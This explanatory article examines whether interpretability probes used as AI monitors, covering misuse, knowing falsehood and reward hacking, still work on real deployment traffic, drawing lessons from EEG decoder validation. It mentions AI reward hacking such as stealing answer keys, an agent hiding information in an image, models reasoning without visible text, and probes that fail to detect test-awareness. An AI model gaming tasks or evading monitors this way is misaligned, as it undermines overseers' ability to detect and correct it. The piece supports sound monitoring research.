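# Testing whether interpretability probes trained on controlled prompts still track a model's states on deployment traffic

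## What a probe measures, and how deployment traffic differs from controlled prompts

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and outputs a score for one property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model is generating a statement it internally represents as false. Alain and Bengio introduced the simplest version, the linear probe, in 2016. Developers now use probes as monitors because the model already computes the activations, so running a probe adds only a little arithmetic.

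Researchers usually train a probe on controlled prompts, which are short texts written or selected so that only the property being probed varies. They then run it on deployment traffic, which consists of real conversations and long runs of agents working with tools. Because this traffic differs from the training data, a probe can separate its training examples perfectly and still fail on deployment traffic, or seem to succeed while measuring something else.

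Laboratories already run monitors of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes now running in Google's user-facing models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the team does not yet think these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools produce sentences rather than a number, but the question of whether probes still track a model's states on real traffic applies to them too.

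Meanwhile, the alternative to probes is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its written reasoning reveals less.

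### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of thousands of numbers for each token. These vectors are called activations. A token's activations depend on the token and the text before it, so the same word has different activations in different conversations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, observe that activations carry rich information about the model's computations but are opaque to humans. Anyone building a probe must choose which activations it uses. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer from the middle of the model, while Anthropic's recent probes use all layers, as *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026)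 points out.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a vector of three numbers, x = (1, 0.5, 2), with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1.5, gives a score of 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe counts the case as positive. On data much like the training data, 0.73 may be close to the actual probability that the case is positive, but on other data it is only a score.

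The weights come from labelled examples. In logistic regression, the usual method, each example has a label ℓ of 1 (property present) or 0 (absent). Writing p for the sigmoid output, the fitting procedure searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all examples:

loss = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when p is near the label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong extreme. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a small multiple of (ℓ − p)x to w. This moves w towards the activations of positive examples that scored too low and away from those of negative examples that scored too high. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many choices of w fit the training data perfectly, so practitioners add a penalty on large weights. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*,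 Tillman and Mossing (2025) probed a version of ChatGPT-4o and got their best results on raw activations with a heavy penalty.

A cruder method skips the search and subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: w = μ₊ − μ₋. Setting b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses simple synthetic code examples to build such a direction, which detects reward hacking, where an agent games its task (by stealing the answer key, for instance) instead of doing it. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so if the positive examples happen to mention money more often, that goes into w as well. Logistic regression has the same problem, because using any feature that helps separate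 the training examples lowers the loss.

### One score per conversation

The formula scores one token at a time, but a monitor needs to classify a whole conversation. Pooling combines the token scores into one score for the conversation. The obvious method is to average them. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so a team needs to store only one vector per training text.

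Averaging token scores suits short prompts, but in a long conversation the other tokens can dilute the signal from an incriminating passage. Suppose 20 incriminating tokens score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average is 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. In a 1,000-token conversation with the same 20 tokens, the average is −0.9, or 0.29 after the sigmoid.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, encountered this problem when detecting requests for help with biological weapons, and addressed it with an exponential moving average. At each token, the running value becomes the mean of the new token's score and the previous running value. The conversation's score is the highest running value reached. One token scoring 1 among zeros brings the running value to 0.5, and three in a row bring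 it to 0.875, so a short burst can raise the conversation's score substantially wherever it occurs. This probe differed from the averaging probe only in how it pooled token scores. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The moving-average probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much.

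Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution, but it makes false positives more likely on longer prompts. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens would set off the probe 1% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens 63% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so the rate would probably rise more slowly with length.

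A probe can also read only the last token, which Tillman and Mossing found substantially better than averaging normalised activations. They also tried appending a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reading the activations after it, as did Cunningham and colleagues. This is a reasonable way to detect a property of the text but a more doubtful way to detect a state of the model, because the probe then reads how the model judges a passage it is given, which may differ from the state the model was in while writing that passage.

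Learned probes fit more of the procedure to data. One type passes each token's vector through a small neural network before pooling. An attention probe computes a value and a relevance score for each token, then averages the values with weights that grow exponentially with relevance, so a few highly relevant tokens can dominate the average over a long text. Kramár and colleagues combine several such averages. They also designed variants that take a maximum instead, because existing probes did not generalize from short inputs to long ones. They found that probes started from different random weights vary considerably, especially non-linear probes. A more flexible probe can fit subtler patterns, including accidental ones in the training prompts.

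### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a probe for false statements scores ten conversations, and in four of them the model really did state something it held false.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State present? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The base rate, the share of positive cases in the data, is 40%. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags five conversations, three of which are positive. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 3/5 or 60%. Recall, the share of positive cases that the probe flags, is 3/4 or 75%. The false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the probe flags, is 2/6 or 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes both false positives and cuts recall to 50%.

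AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. The positives at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all six negatives, the one at 0.70 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than four. The positive scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

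This probe has an AUROC of 0.875, but it can catch only half the positives if no false alarms are allowed. A monitor on heavy traffic has to work at a false positive rate near zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for judging whether a classifier is fit for production. They compute a version that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically to give the low rates more weight.

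### Controlled prompts and deployment traffic

A typical controlled dataset for a lie-detecting probe starts from a list of plain facts. The researcher places a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" once after an instruction to speak as an honest person and once after an instruction to speak as a dishonest person, and records the activations over the sentence each time. A few hundred facts give a few hundred matched pairs. The strength of this design is that the sentence is identical within each pair, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. But the sentence is also true both times, and the model presumably believes it both times, so the label records which instruction was given, which is not quite the state the probe is supposed to detect.

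Datasets for misuse probes are larger but still controlled. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them to a specification, and the team disguised some with ciphers, jailbreak templates and other languages. The probes read the activations of a different model, from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

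Deployment traffic differs from such material in at least six ways:

- It is longer. Agent transcripts can stretch into the millions of tokens, according to Goodfire. Kramár and colleagues deliberately kept long inputs out of training, because including them raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results, so the gap in length is partly a matter of budget.
- It has many turns. A model may state one falsehood in its third reply and be truthful in the other thirty, and a single label for the whole conversation fits that badly.
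- Much of an agent's context is tool output, such as web pages, code and error logs, which neither the user nor the model wrote. An agent reading a news story about fraud will have activations to do with fraud.
- Topics, languages and formats mix freely. Tillman and Mossing treat the step from English to other languages, and from isolated passages to chat, as separate tests of whether a probe generalises. Ordinary traffic crosses both boundaries all the time.
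- Positive cases are often rare. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic, against half of their training set, and precision suffers accordingly. It depends on the state, though: Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks.
- It comes without labels. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. For a harmful request, a careful reader of the text can at least supply the label. For a state of the model the text may not settle the matter, and the label has to come from a criterion behaviour, some action or answer that counts as evidence of the state and that someone recorded without using the probe.

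### Three ways to fail

On deployment traffic, a probe may no longer score positive cases above negative ones. AUROC then falls towards 0.5, and changing the threshold does not help. Detecting this failure requires labelled cases from sources the probe was not trained on, with AUROC calculated separately for each source. A leave-one-dataset-out test uses existing datasets, training the probe on all but one and testing it on the one left out. A labelled sample of traffic allows the probe to be tested directly on deployment data.

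A probe's threshold can also stop working while its ranking stays the same. If every score in the table of ten were halved, as dilution in longer conversations might roughly do, the order would not change and AUROC would still be 0.875, but the top score would be 0.475 and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. With maximum pooling, the scores would more likely drift upwards and give reviewers too many flags to handle. AUROC doesn't detect either problem. Testing for them means fixing the threshold in advance, then counting how much harmless traffic the probe flags and how many known positives it catches. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on one distribution of data and test on another for this reason. Of the three failures, this is the easiest to repair, because the threshold can be changed without training a new probe.

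A probe that ranks traffic well because of something other than the state is much harder to notice. If the four positives in the table all came from role-play and the six negatives from help with coding, a probe for fiction could reach 0.875 as easily as a probe for falsehood. As long as role-play and falsehood occur together in the test data, none of the accuracy measures would show which of the two the probe detects. Goodfire looked at which internet texts most strongly activate its reward-hacking direction. One is about processors designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another is about a machine learning agent that hid information in an image. This is good evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but both texts describe cheating by someone or something else, so the score might also rise when an agent merely reads about cheating.

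Testing whether a probe tracks the state or a suspected confound requires cases where one is present without the other, such as truthful role-play and lies told in the middle of a coding session. A text-only baseline, which is a classifier given the same words without the activations, indicates how much of the probe's accuracy is achievable from the text alone. In steering, the researcher intervenes on the activations by adding or removing the probe's direction, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

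## How EEG research tests a decoder on new people, tasks and datasets

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp through electrodes in a cap. The voltages reflect the combined activity of many neurons, mixed with signals from muscles, eye movements and the equipment. An EEG decoder is a classifier that uses these voltages to infer a mental state or an intention, such as how tired a driver is or which hand a person is imagining moving. A two-second recording from 128 electrodes at 100 samples per second contains 25,600 numbers, which the decoder turns into one label or score.

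An EEG decoder infers a person's mental state from brain recordings, much as a probe infers a model's state from activations. Researchers train EEG decoders on laboratory recordings but want to use them on people, equipment and activities that the training data did not include, and probes raise a similar problem. A decoder that scores well in the laboratory may have learned to detect something other than the mental state. EEG researchers therefore use a series of increasingly difficult tests, with test data from the same recordings as the training data, a new session, a new person, a new task or a new dataset.

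### Random splits and leakage

In the easiest test, researchers cut the recordings into short samples, shuffle them and hold some back for testing. They usually use k-fold cross-validation, which divides the samples into k groups, then trains on all but one group and tests on that one, repeating this for each group. A good score rules out mere memorisation of the training samples but little else, because a test sample may come from the second right after a training sample.

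EEG signals drift during a recording for reasons unrelated to the state of interest. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, list shifting electrodes, growing drowsiness, fading nervousness and squinting from eye strain as causes. Samples from the same few minutes therefore resemble each other. If the person was in one condition throughout those minutes, a decoder can get the condition right by detecting which minutes a sample came from. This is a form of leakage, in which the decoder benefits during testing from information it won't have in use.

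*k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023) shows how large the effect can be. White and Power used recordings of 15 people watching film clips chosen to evoke positive, neutral or negative emotions, and took 185 one-second samples from each clip. With a random four-way split, each clip contributed about 139 samples to training and 46 to testing. Decoders distinguished negative clips from neutral ones with 90.9% accuracy. When White and Power swapped the labels of half the clips in each class, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with emotion, accuracy was 92.1%.

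The decoder could score this well on meaningless labels because every sample from a clip still had the same label, so it only had to identify which clip a sample came from. When White and Power kept all the samples from a clip on the same side of the split, accuracy on the swapped labels never rose significantly above chance. Researchers can easily run the same check on probes by giving whole conversations random labels and then cutting them into passages. If the probe still scores well on the test passages, it is recognizing conversations that appear on both sides of the split.

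Keeping clips whole can still give a misleading accuracy. White and Power measured a reference accuracy using short trials that supplied one sample each. Random splits overestimated that accuracy by up to 25%, while splits that kept each trial's samples together underestimated it by up to 11%. With few training trials, a decoder can learn features of those trials that don't recur in the test trials. White and Power recommend taking fewer samples from each trial and reporting the accuracy from both kinds of split.

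Leakage can also change which method looks best. Schroeder and colleagues compared splitting schemes on three datasets with 74 participants, who did memory tasks of varying difficulty. Accuracy differed by up to 12.7% for one type of classifier and up to 30.4% for another, depending on whether the split kept each block of the recording whole. A researcher who uses a leaky split to choose a classifier may therefore pick the one whose accuracy is most inflated by the leak.

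Repeated content can cause leakage even without drift. In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind used recordings of people who saw 72 images, each 72 times in random order. They sorted the images into 12 meaningless groups, each with one human face, one fruit or vegetable, and so on. Guessing would give 8.3% accuracy, but the best network reached 16.7% because it had learned to recognise individual images. The same kind of leakage can affect a probe when a fact or template appears in both training and test prompts.

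The effect of each kind of leakage depends on the task. *CoupleFlow* (2026) covers decoders that infer which of two speakers a person is listening to. Testing on other parts of the training trials raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points, while reusing the same stories in separate trials raised it by at most 2.0.

### New sessions and new people

A stricter test holds out a whole session, usually a recording from another day. A decoder can't pass this test by relying on the drift or electrode placement of one recording, but it may still rely on features peculiar to the person. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting data by session, block or person and choosing features using only the training data. Choosing features on the full dataset also leaks information from the test data, as does picking a probe's layer by looking at test results.

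The gap in accuracy between pooled and held-out sessions is sometimes small. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) compares the two on three datasets of people imagining speech. Pooling raised accuracy by only 0.016 on average, and in one of the six comparisons the held-out accuracy was higher. Only one of the datasets had separate sessions, so for the others the comparison held out a run or a block of trials. Drift inflates accuracy when it correlates with the label, as it does when a person spends three minutes on each clip. The gap here is probably small because experiments of this sort use short trials in random order, which White and Power note usually prevents this problem.

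Testing on a new person is harder because people's EEG signals differ so much. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences to brain anatomy, skull thickness, baseline rhythms and the mental strategies people use. It cites a neural network that identified which of 40 people a recording came from 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 2.5%. In the standard test, leave-one-subject-out, researchers train the decoder on everyone but one person, test it on that person and repeat for each person in the dataset.

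Testing on new people matters most when each person has only one label, as in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. If samples from the same patient are in both the training and test data, a decoder can identify the patient and output the diagnosis it learned for them. Li and colleagues report that accuracy in such cases can drop from over 95% to about 60% on new people. A misuse probe could similarly learn to identify where a prompt came from if all its harmful prompts came from one source and all its harmless ones from another.

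When the label changes within a person, as with emotions or imagined movements, knowing who the person is doesn't reveal the label. But the same state looks different in different people, so a boundary that separates happy from sad in one person may be in the wrong place for another.

Some decoders that look promising have little success on new people. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) tested whether 13 decoders could identify which of five vowels a new listener had heard. Its analysis counts each held-out listener as an independent observation, rather than each of the 36,102 predictions or each random seed. This is sensible because another thousand trials from one person provide little information about the next person. Likewise, ten thousand prompts from one template are much weaker evidence about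 a probe than ten thousand independent prompts would be.

### Adapting to a new person

In domain adaptation, the training procedure can use data from the new person or dataset the decoder will be tested on, usually without labels. Domain generalization is harder because the training procedure has no data from the target, so results from the two are not comparable.

For probes on deployment traffic, adaptation is often the realistic case, because unlabelled conversations are plentiful.

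Euclidean alignment, which He and Wu published in 2019, is a simple adaptation method that needs no labels. It rescales each person's recordings so that their average covariance is the same as everyone else's. Let X_i be a person's i-th trial, with one row per electrode and one column for each of T time points. The signals are filtered so that each row averages about zero. The method has four steps:

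1. Compute the covariance matrix of each trial, C_i = X_i X_iᵀ / T. Its diagonal gives the strength of the signal at each electrode, and its other entries show how far pairs of electrodes rise and fall together.
2. Average these matrices over the person's n trials: R = (C₁ + … + C_n)/n.
3. Compute R^(−1/2), the symmetric matrix that gives the inverse of R when multiplied by itself.
4. Replace each trial with R^(−1/2) X_i.

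The average covariance of the transformed trials is R^(−1/2) R R^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. Each electrode therefore has an average variance of 1, and the average covariance between any two electrodes is 0. This holds for every person, so a new person's data is on the same scale as the data from the people the decoder was trained on.

Suppose one electrode is uncorrelated with the others, and its average variance is 4 for Anna and 100 for Ben, whose skull is thinner. When either imagines moving a hand, the variance doubles, to 8 for Anna and 200 for Ben. A threshold of 50 would classify all of Ben's trials as imagined movement and none of Anna's. After alignment, both have an average variance of 1 and a variance of 2 during imagined movement, so one threshold works for both.

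Alignment assumes that differences between people's averages are unrelated to the state. If Ben had imagined moving his hand in nearly every trial, his average would include the effect, and alignment would remove much of it. Probes would be vulnerable to this because base rates in traffic differ so much from those in training data. Suppose a probe gives positives a score of about 2 and negatives about −2, and half its training examples are positive, so the average is 0. In traffic with 1% positives, the average is −1.96. Shifting all the scores to make this average 0 would preserve their ranking but put the negatives at −0.04, so ordinary variation would push almost half of them over a threshold of 0.

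### New tasks

A decoder trained on one task may fail on another, even if the state it is meant to detect is the same. Testing it on a new task checks whether it depends on the images, instructions or movements of the training task.

The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge tested decoders on people who weren't in the training data. *EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21, recorded with 128 electrodes during six tasks. In one task, people watched two flickering patterns and pressed a button when one became more prominent than the other. For the competition's first challenge, decoders had to predict how quickly a person would respond in this task. The organisers tested the decoders on unreleased recordings, which teams never had access to because they submitted code.

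Response time is an unusual target for an EEG decoder because it measures something the person did. Most EEG labels record what the experimenter showed or asked for, and a person told to imagine moving their left hand may be thinking about something else. Response time is therefore a criterion behaviour, though a decoder can also predict it without tracking the state behind it.

The competition scored predictions by normalised root mean square error, which divides the typical size of the errors by the standard deviation of the true response times:

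nRMSE = √(mean of (true − predicted)²) / standard deviation of the true values

In the 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition, a perfect decoder would score 0 and one that always predicts the mean would score 1. The *Final Leaderboard* lists the top three scores as 0.88668, 0.90932 and 0.91026. Squaring a score gives the share of the variation in response times that the decoder failed to predict, so the winner predicted about 21% of the variation and the runner-up about 17%. The competition had 1,183 teams or participants and more than 8,000 submissions.

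The task was hard, which helps explain why these scores look poor. Baimam Boukar, Fonya and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding* that two standard networks scored 0.999 on the same dataset, no better than predicting the mean. The paper's best decoder scored 0.980, explaining about 4% of the variation, on data also used for tuning. *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC* (Yang) reports that the competition's winning team first trained its model on over 8 million segments of EEG.

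The *NeurIPS 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge* ended up testing decoders more on new people than on a new task. The original plan was to predict response times from recordings of a different, passive task. But the organisers told contestants in a forum thread that they needed training data only from the button-pressing task, so a team could train and test on the same task.

Even when tested on new people, a decoder can predict response times without detecting when the brain prepares the response. Aimoldin, Mussabayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding*, point out that it could instead rely on signs of how fast a person typically is or how difficult the trial is. To check, they shifted the start of the two-second EEG window. Decoders estimate the response time from the start of this window, so if a decoder locates the response,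 its estimate should fall by 100 milliseconds when the window starts 100 milliseconds later. Their decoders' estimates moved, especially after training on shifted windows, but by less than they should have. Finding this shortcut took a test aimed at it, because testing on new people had not ruled it out.

The competition also had a leak in its second challenge, where decoders had to predict a measure of mental health for new people. The organisers forgot to shuffle the test samples, and some teams exploited the fact that neighbouring samples probably came from the same person. Even so, only three teams scored below 0.99, and the best score was 0.97843 (lower is better). Keeping the people in the training and test data separate doesn't prevent leakage within the test data.

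### New datasets

A new dataset usually changes the people, the laboratory, the headset and the instructions together, and sometimes the set of labels too. A good score on a new dataset shows that the decoder doesn't depend on one laboratory's practices, but a bad score is harder to interpret because any of these changes could have caused it.

A change in the headset alone can break a decoder. In *What Robustness Evaluation Is Needed Toward Practical Usage of EEG Decoding Models?*, Wang and Li trained four networks to tell which of four movements a person was imagining, using 22 electrodes. Shuffling the order of the electrodes at test time, with every signal intact, cut accuracy from about 0.60 to between 0.26 and 0.29, where guessing gives 0.25. With half the electrodes missing, accuracy was 0.29 to 0.31, hardly better than with shuffled ones, although Wang and Li consider the networks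 much more tolerant of missing electrodes.

The 2021 BEETL competition (Benchmarks for EEG Transfer Learning) combined new people with new datasets. *2021 BEETL Competition* (Wei, Faisal and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks. In the first, teams trained decoders of sleep stages mainly on people under 65 and applied them to older people, with five labelled examples from each of two older age groups. In the second, decoders had to classify imagined movements as left hand, right hand or anything else. Teams could train on three public datasets with 170 people in total, and the final test used five people from two other datasets with different electrodes and instructions.

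| | Sleep stages, new age groups | Imagined movement, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.6% | 49.9% |
| Cogitat (1st overall) | 65.55% | 76.33% |
| wduong (2nd) | 68.66% | 71.33% |
| ms01 (3rd) | 65.57% | 59.87% |
| nik-sm (4th) | 69.23% | 54.47% |
| michaln (5th) | 66.78% | 56.47% |

The top five teams scored within four points of each other on sleep stages but were spread across 22 points on imagined movement, so the method mattered much more when the dataset changed. The two best teams both aligned the data between people. Wduong used Euclidean alignment, while Cogitat standardised its network's internal features separately for each person. Cogitat won the imagined movement task even though it used only one of the three training datasets, to keep the transfer simple.

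However, the organisers supplied some labelled trials from each person in the final imagined-movement test, and the baseline was trained only on those trials. The scores therefore measure how much other datasets help when a decoder already has some labelled data from the new person. They don't show how well a decoder would do on a new dataset without any adjustment.

More recent work uses EEG foundation models, which are large networks trained on many recordings, mostly without labels. Researchers often keep such a network fixed and train a linear classifier on its internal activations, as one trains a linear probe on a language model. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on 58 tasks from 54 datasets, holding out people wherever that made sense. It compared the models with EEGConformer, a smaller network trained for each task. Only five of the ten ranked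 better than EEGConformer when kept fixed, and seven did when fully retrained for each task.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. BrainOmni, the top-ranked model with fixed weights, reached 99.3% balanced accuracy at telling people with major depression from healthy people, but only 40.6% at detecting Parkinson's disease, below the 50% expected from guessing. Tasks with natural stimuli, such as working out which of two speakers a person was listening to, were among the hardest. Foundation models trained on more datasets tended to rank better, while the number of people and hours of recording mattered less. This suggests that more varied sources help more than a larger volume of data, though the comparison covers only ten models, which differed in many other ways.

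Lu and colleagues trained a new classifier for every dataset, so their benchmark measures whether the foundation model's activations are useful on new people, not whether one classifier works on several datasets. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, came closer by testing whether the choice of layer transfers. They picked the best layer on one dataset, then trained a new classifier on that layer for another dataset. The chosen layer beat the final layer in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five pairs of datasets. For sleep stages and imagined movement, it beat the final layer by 1.1 to 5.0 points and scored within 0.3 points of a layer picked directly on the second dataset.

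Fu and colleagues also identified four directions in the activations that were useful for sleep staging on the first dataset, then removed them from the activations on the second. This sharply reduced an existing classifier's performance, but training a new one recovered most of the loss, so the activations evidently held much of the same information in other directions. For interpretability probes, this suggests that a layer chosen on controlled prompts may well remain a good choice on other data, even if the probe itself has to be retrained.

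The benchmark of Lu and colleagues, the transfer tests of Fu and colleagues, and BEETL all fit something to labelled data from the target, so none of them shows how far an unchanged decoder's accuracy falls. A leave-one-dataset-out test is stricter, because it allows no labelled examples from the held-out dataset and no retraining on it. This test is easier to run for language-model probes than for EEG decoders, because all the datasets can go through the same model.

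### How far the comparison holds for language models

Each thing that changes between EEG recordings has a rough counterpart for probes.

| EEG | Language model | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | Poor. Electrodes sit in similar places on different heads, but the hundredth number in one model's activations has no counterpart in a separately trained model's. A new model normally needs a new probe. |
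| Session | Version of the same model | Fair. After light further training, the layers and vector lengths are the same, but the directions that matter may have moved. |
| Headset | Prompt format, such as chat markers, system instructions or tool output | Loose. A headset changes how researchers measure the brain, while a prompt format changes what the model itself processes. |
| Task | Use, such as coding, role-play or an agent run | Good. In both cases the activity changes and the classifier stays the same. |

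A probe is usually used on the model it was trained on, so tests on new formats and uses matter more for deployment than tests on a new model, the equivalent of a new person in EEG. As in leave-one-subject-out testing, though, all the prompts from one template, author or conversation should be on the same side of the train-test split, because a probe can learn to recognise any of these.

Probes are in some ways easier to test than EEG decoders. An EEG signal is noisy, so a decoder may do badly because the electrodes didn't pick up the state. Researchers can record a language model's activations exactly and completely, so if a probe fails, the cause may be the probe, the label or the way the model represents the state, but not a bad recording.

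A researcher can also run the same text through a model again and get practically the same activations, or change one word and see what difference it makes. An EEG researcher can't show a person the same film clip twice in the same state, because the second time the person has already seen it. Models don't get drowsy between conversations, so the slow drift that misled decoders in White and Power's test has no direct equivalent. But two passages from one conversation still share context, which makes their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the label.

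Steering a model has no close equivalent in people. Stimulating the brain from outside the skull is far less precise than adding a chosen vector at a chosen layer.

In other ways, deployment is harder than anything in these EEG tests. Even a new dataset in EEG research normally contains a known task with a fixed set of labels, such as five stages of sleep, while deployment traffic isn't limited to known tasks or labels. A probe that passes on six held-out datasets has been tested in only six situations, and deployment may include situations of a kind that nobody thought to collect data on.

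A developer may also retrain the model while the probe is in use. A person's brain changes too, but gradually, and nobody is optimising it to behave differently. If the developer keeps the earlier version, it can run the same prompts through both versions and measure how much the activations and the probe's scores have changed. The developer still has to compare the new scores with the new version's behaviour, because retraining may have changed the state itself as well as how the model represents it.

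## Choosing the state and the behaviour that will count as evidence of it

Every test of transfer compares the probe's scores with labels, so a team has to decide what the labels record before collecting data. That choice depends on whether the probe detects a property of the text or a state of the model.

Misuse probes and probes that flag high-stakes conversations detect properties of the text, so careful readers can supply the labels. Such a probe works if its outputs match their labels across a representative sample of traffic, whatever role the activations it reads play in the model.

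Suppose a probe is meant to detect knowing falsehood, and a model writes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. The model may have the date wrong, or it may have the right date but give a wrong one because the system prompt asks for a decoy answer in a quiz. The sentence is the same either way, so the label has to come from a criterion behaviour, such as answering 1066 when asked in a fresh conversation.

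A probe meant to detect a model's state can easily end up detecting a property of the text instead. For example, a team might train a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. The probe might learn only to detect whether a text looks like a benchmark question. It would then closely match people's labels of texts as tests or non-tests, but miss a model's suspicion that a realistic prompt is a test.

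### Criterion validity

Psychologists can't observe anxiety or aptitude directly either. They say a test has criterion validity if its scores agree with a criterion, an outcome they measure separately and accept as evidence of the trait. For a pilot aptitude test, the criterion might be whether a candidate later passes flight training. For a probe, it is a criterion behaviour, as response time was in the EEG Foundation Challenge.

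The criterion used to judge a test must be independent of it. If flight instructors see students' aptitude scores, they may grade the high scorers more leniently, and the test will seem to predict performance better than it does. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. A probe's evaluation has the same flaw if reviewers see the probe's score before they label a conversation, or if the labels come from a second probe trained on the same data.

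Errors in the criterion also distort a probe's score. If the criterion mislabels 10 of 100 runs with the state and 10 of 100 without it, a perfect probe will agree with only 90% of the labels in each group. A less accurate probe could score higher if it shared the criterion's errors. For example, if both mislabel role-play as lying, their agreement on role-play will raise the probe's score.

### Information that a decoder finds and the system doesn't use

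Even when a probe agrees with good labels, we don't know how it gets its answers. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They count something as a representation only if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, and decoding tests only the first condition.

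Their best example is the brain's primary visual area, V1. Scientists know fairly well how V1 encodes the orientation of lines, and a classifier can decode orientation from brain scans of it. But the columns of cells that encode orientation are about 2 mm across in humans, and a typical scan divides the brain into cubes larger than that. The classifier may be using slight imbalances in how each cube samples the columns, biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or the edges of the stimulus. So even where the brain does represent the property, nobody is sure that the classifier relies on that representation.

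One reply is that researchers choose linear classifiers because they can only find information that a downstream neuron could also read out. Ritchie and colleagues answer that a linear classifier, given enough inputs, will still find some combination of them that separates two conditions, and that this need not be the combination the brain uses.

Trusting only the areas where decoding works best doesn't help either. In one cited experiment, researchers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5, although V5 is the area that specialises in motion. Failed decoding is equally hard to interpret. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain face areas strongly represent a face's identity, yet classifiers couldn't decode identity from scans of those areas.

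In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B to tell true statements from false ones. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate. On negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

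In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein therefore add three requirements to accuracy. A belief-like representation should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both represented as true. It should also be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to generate text.

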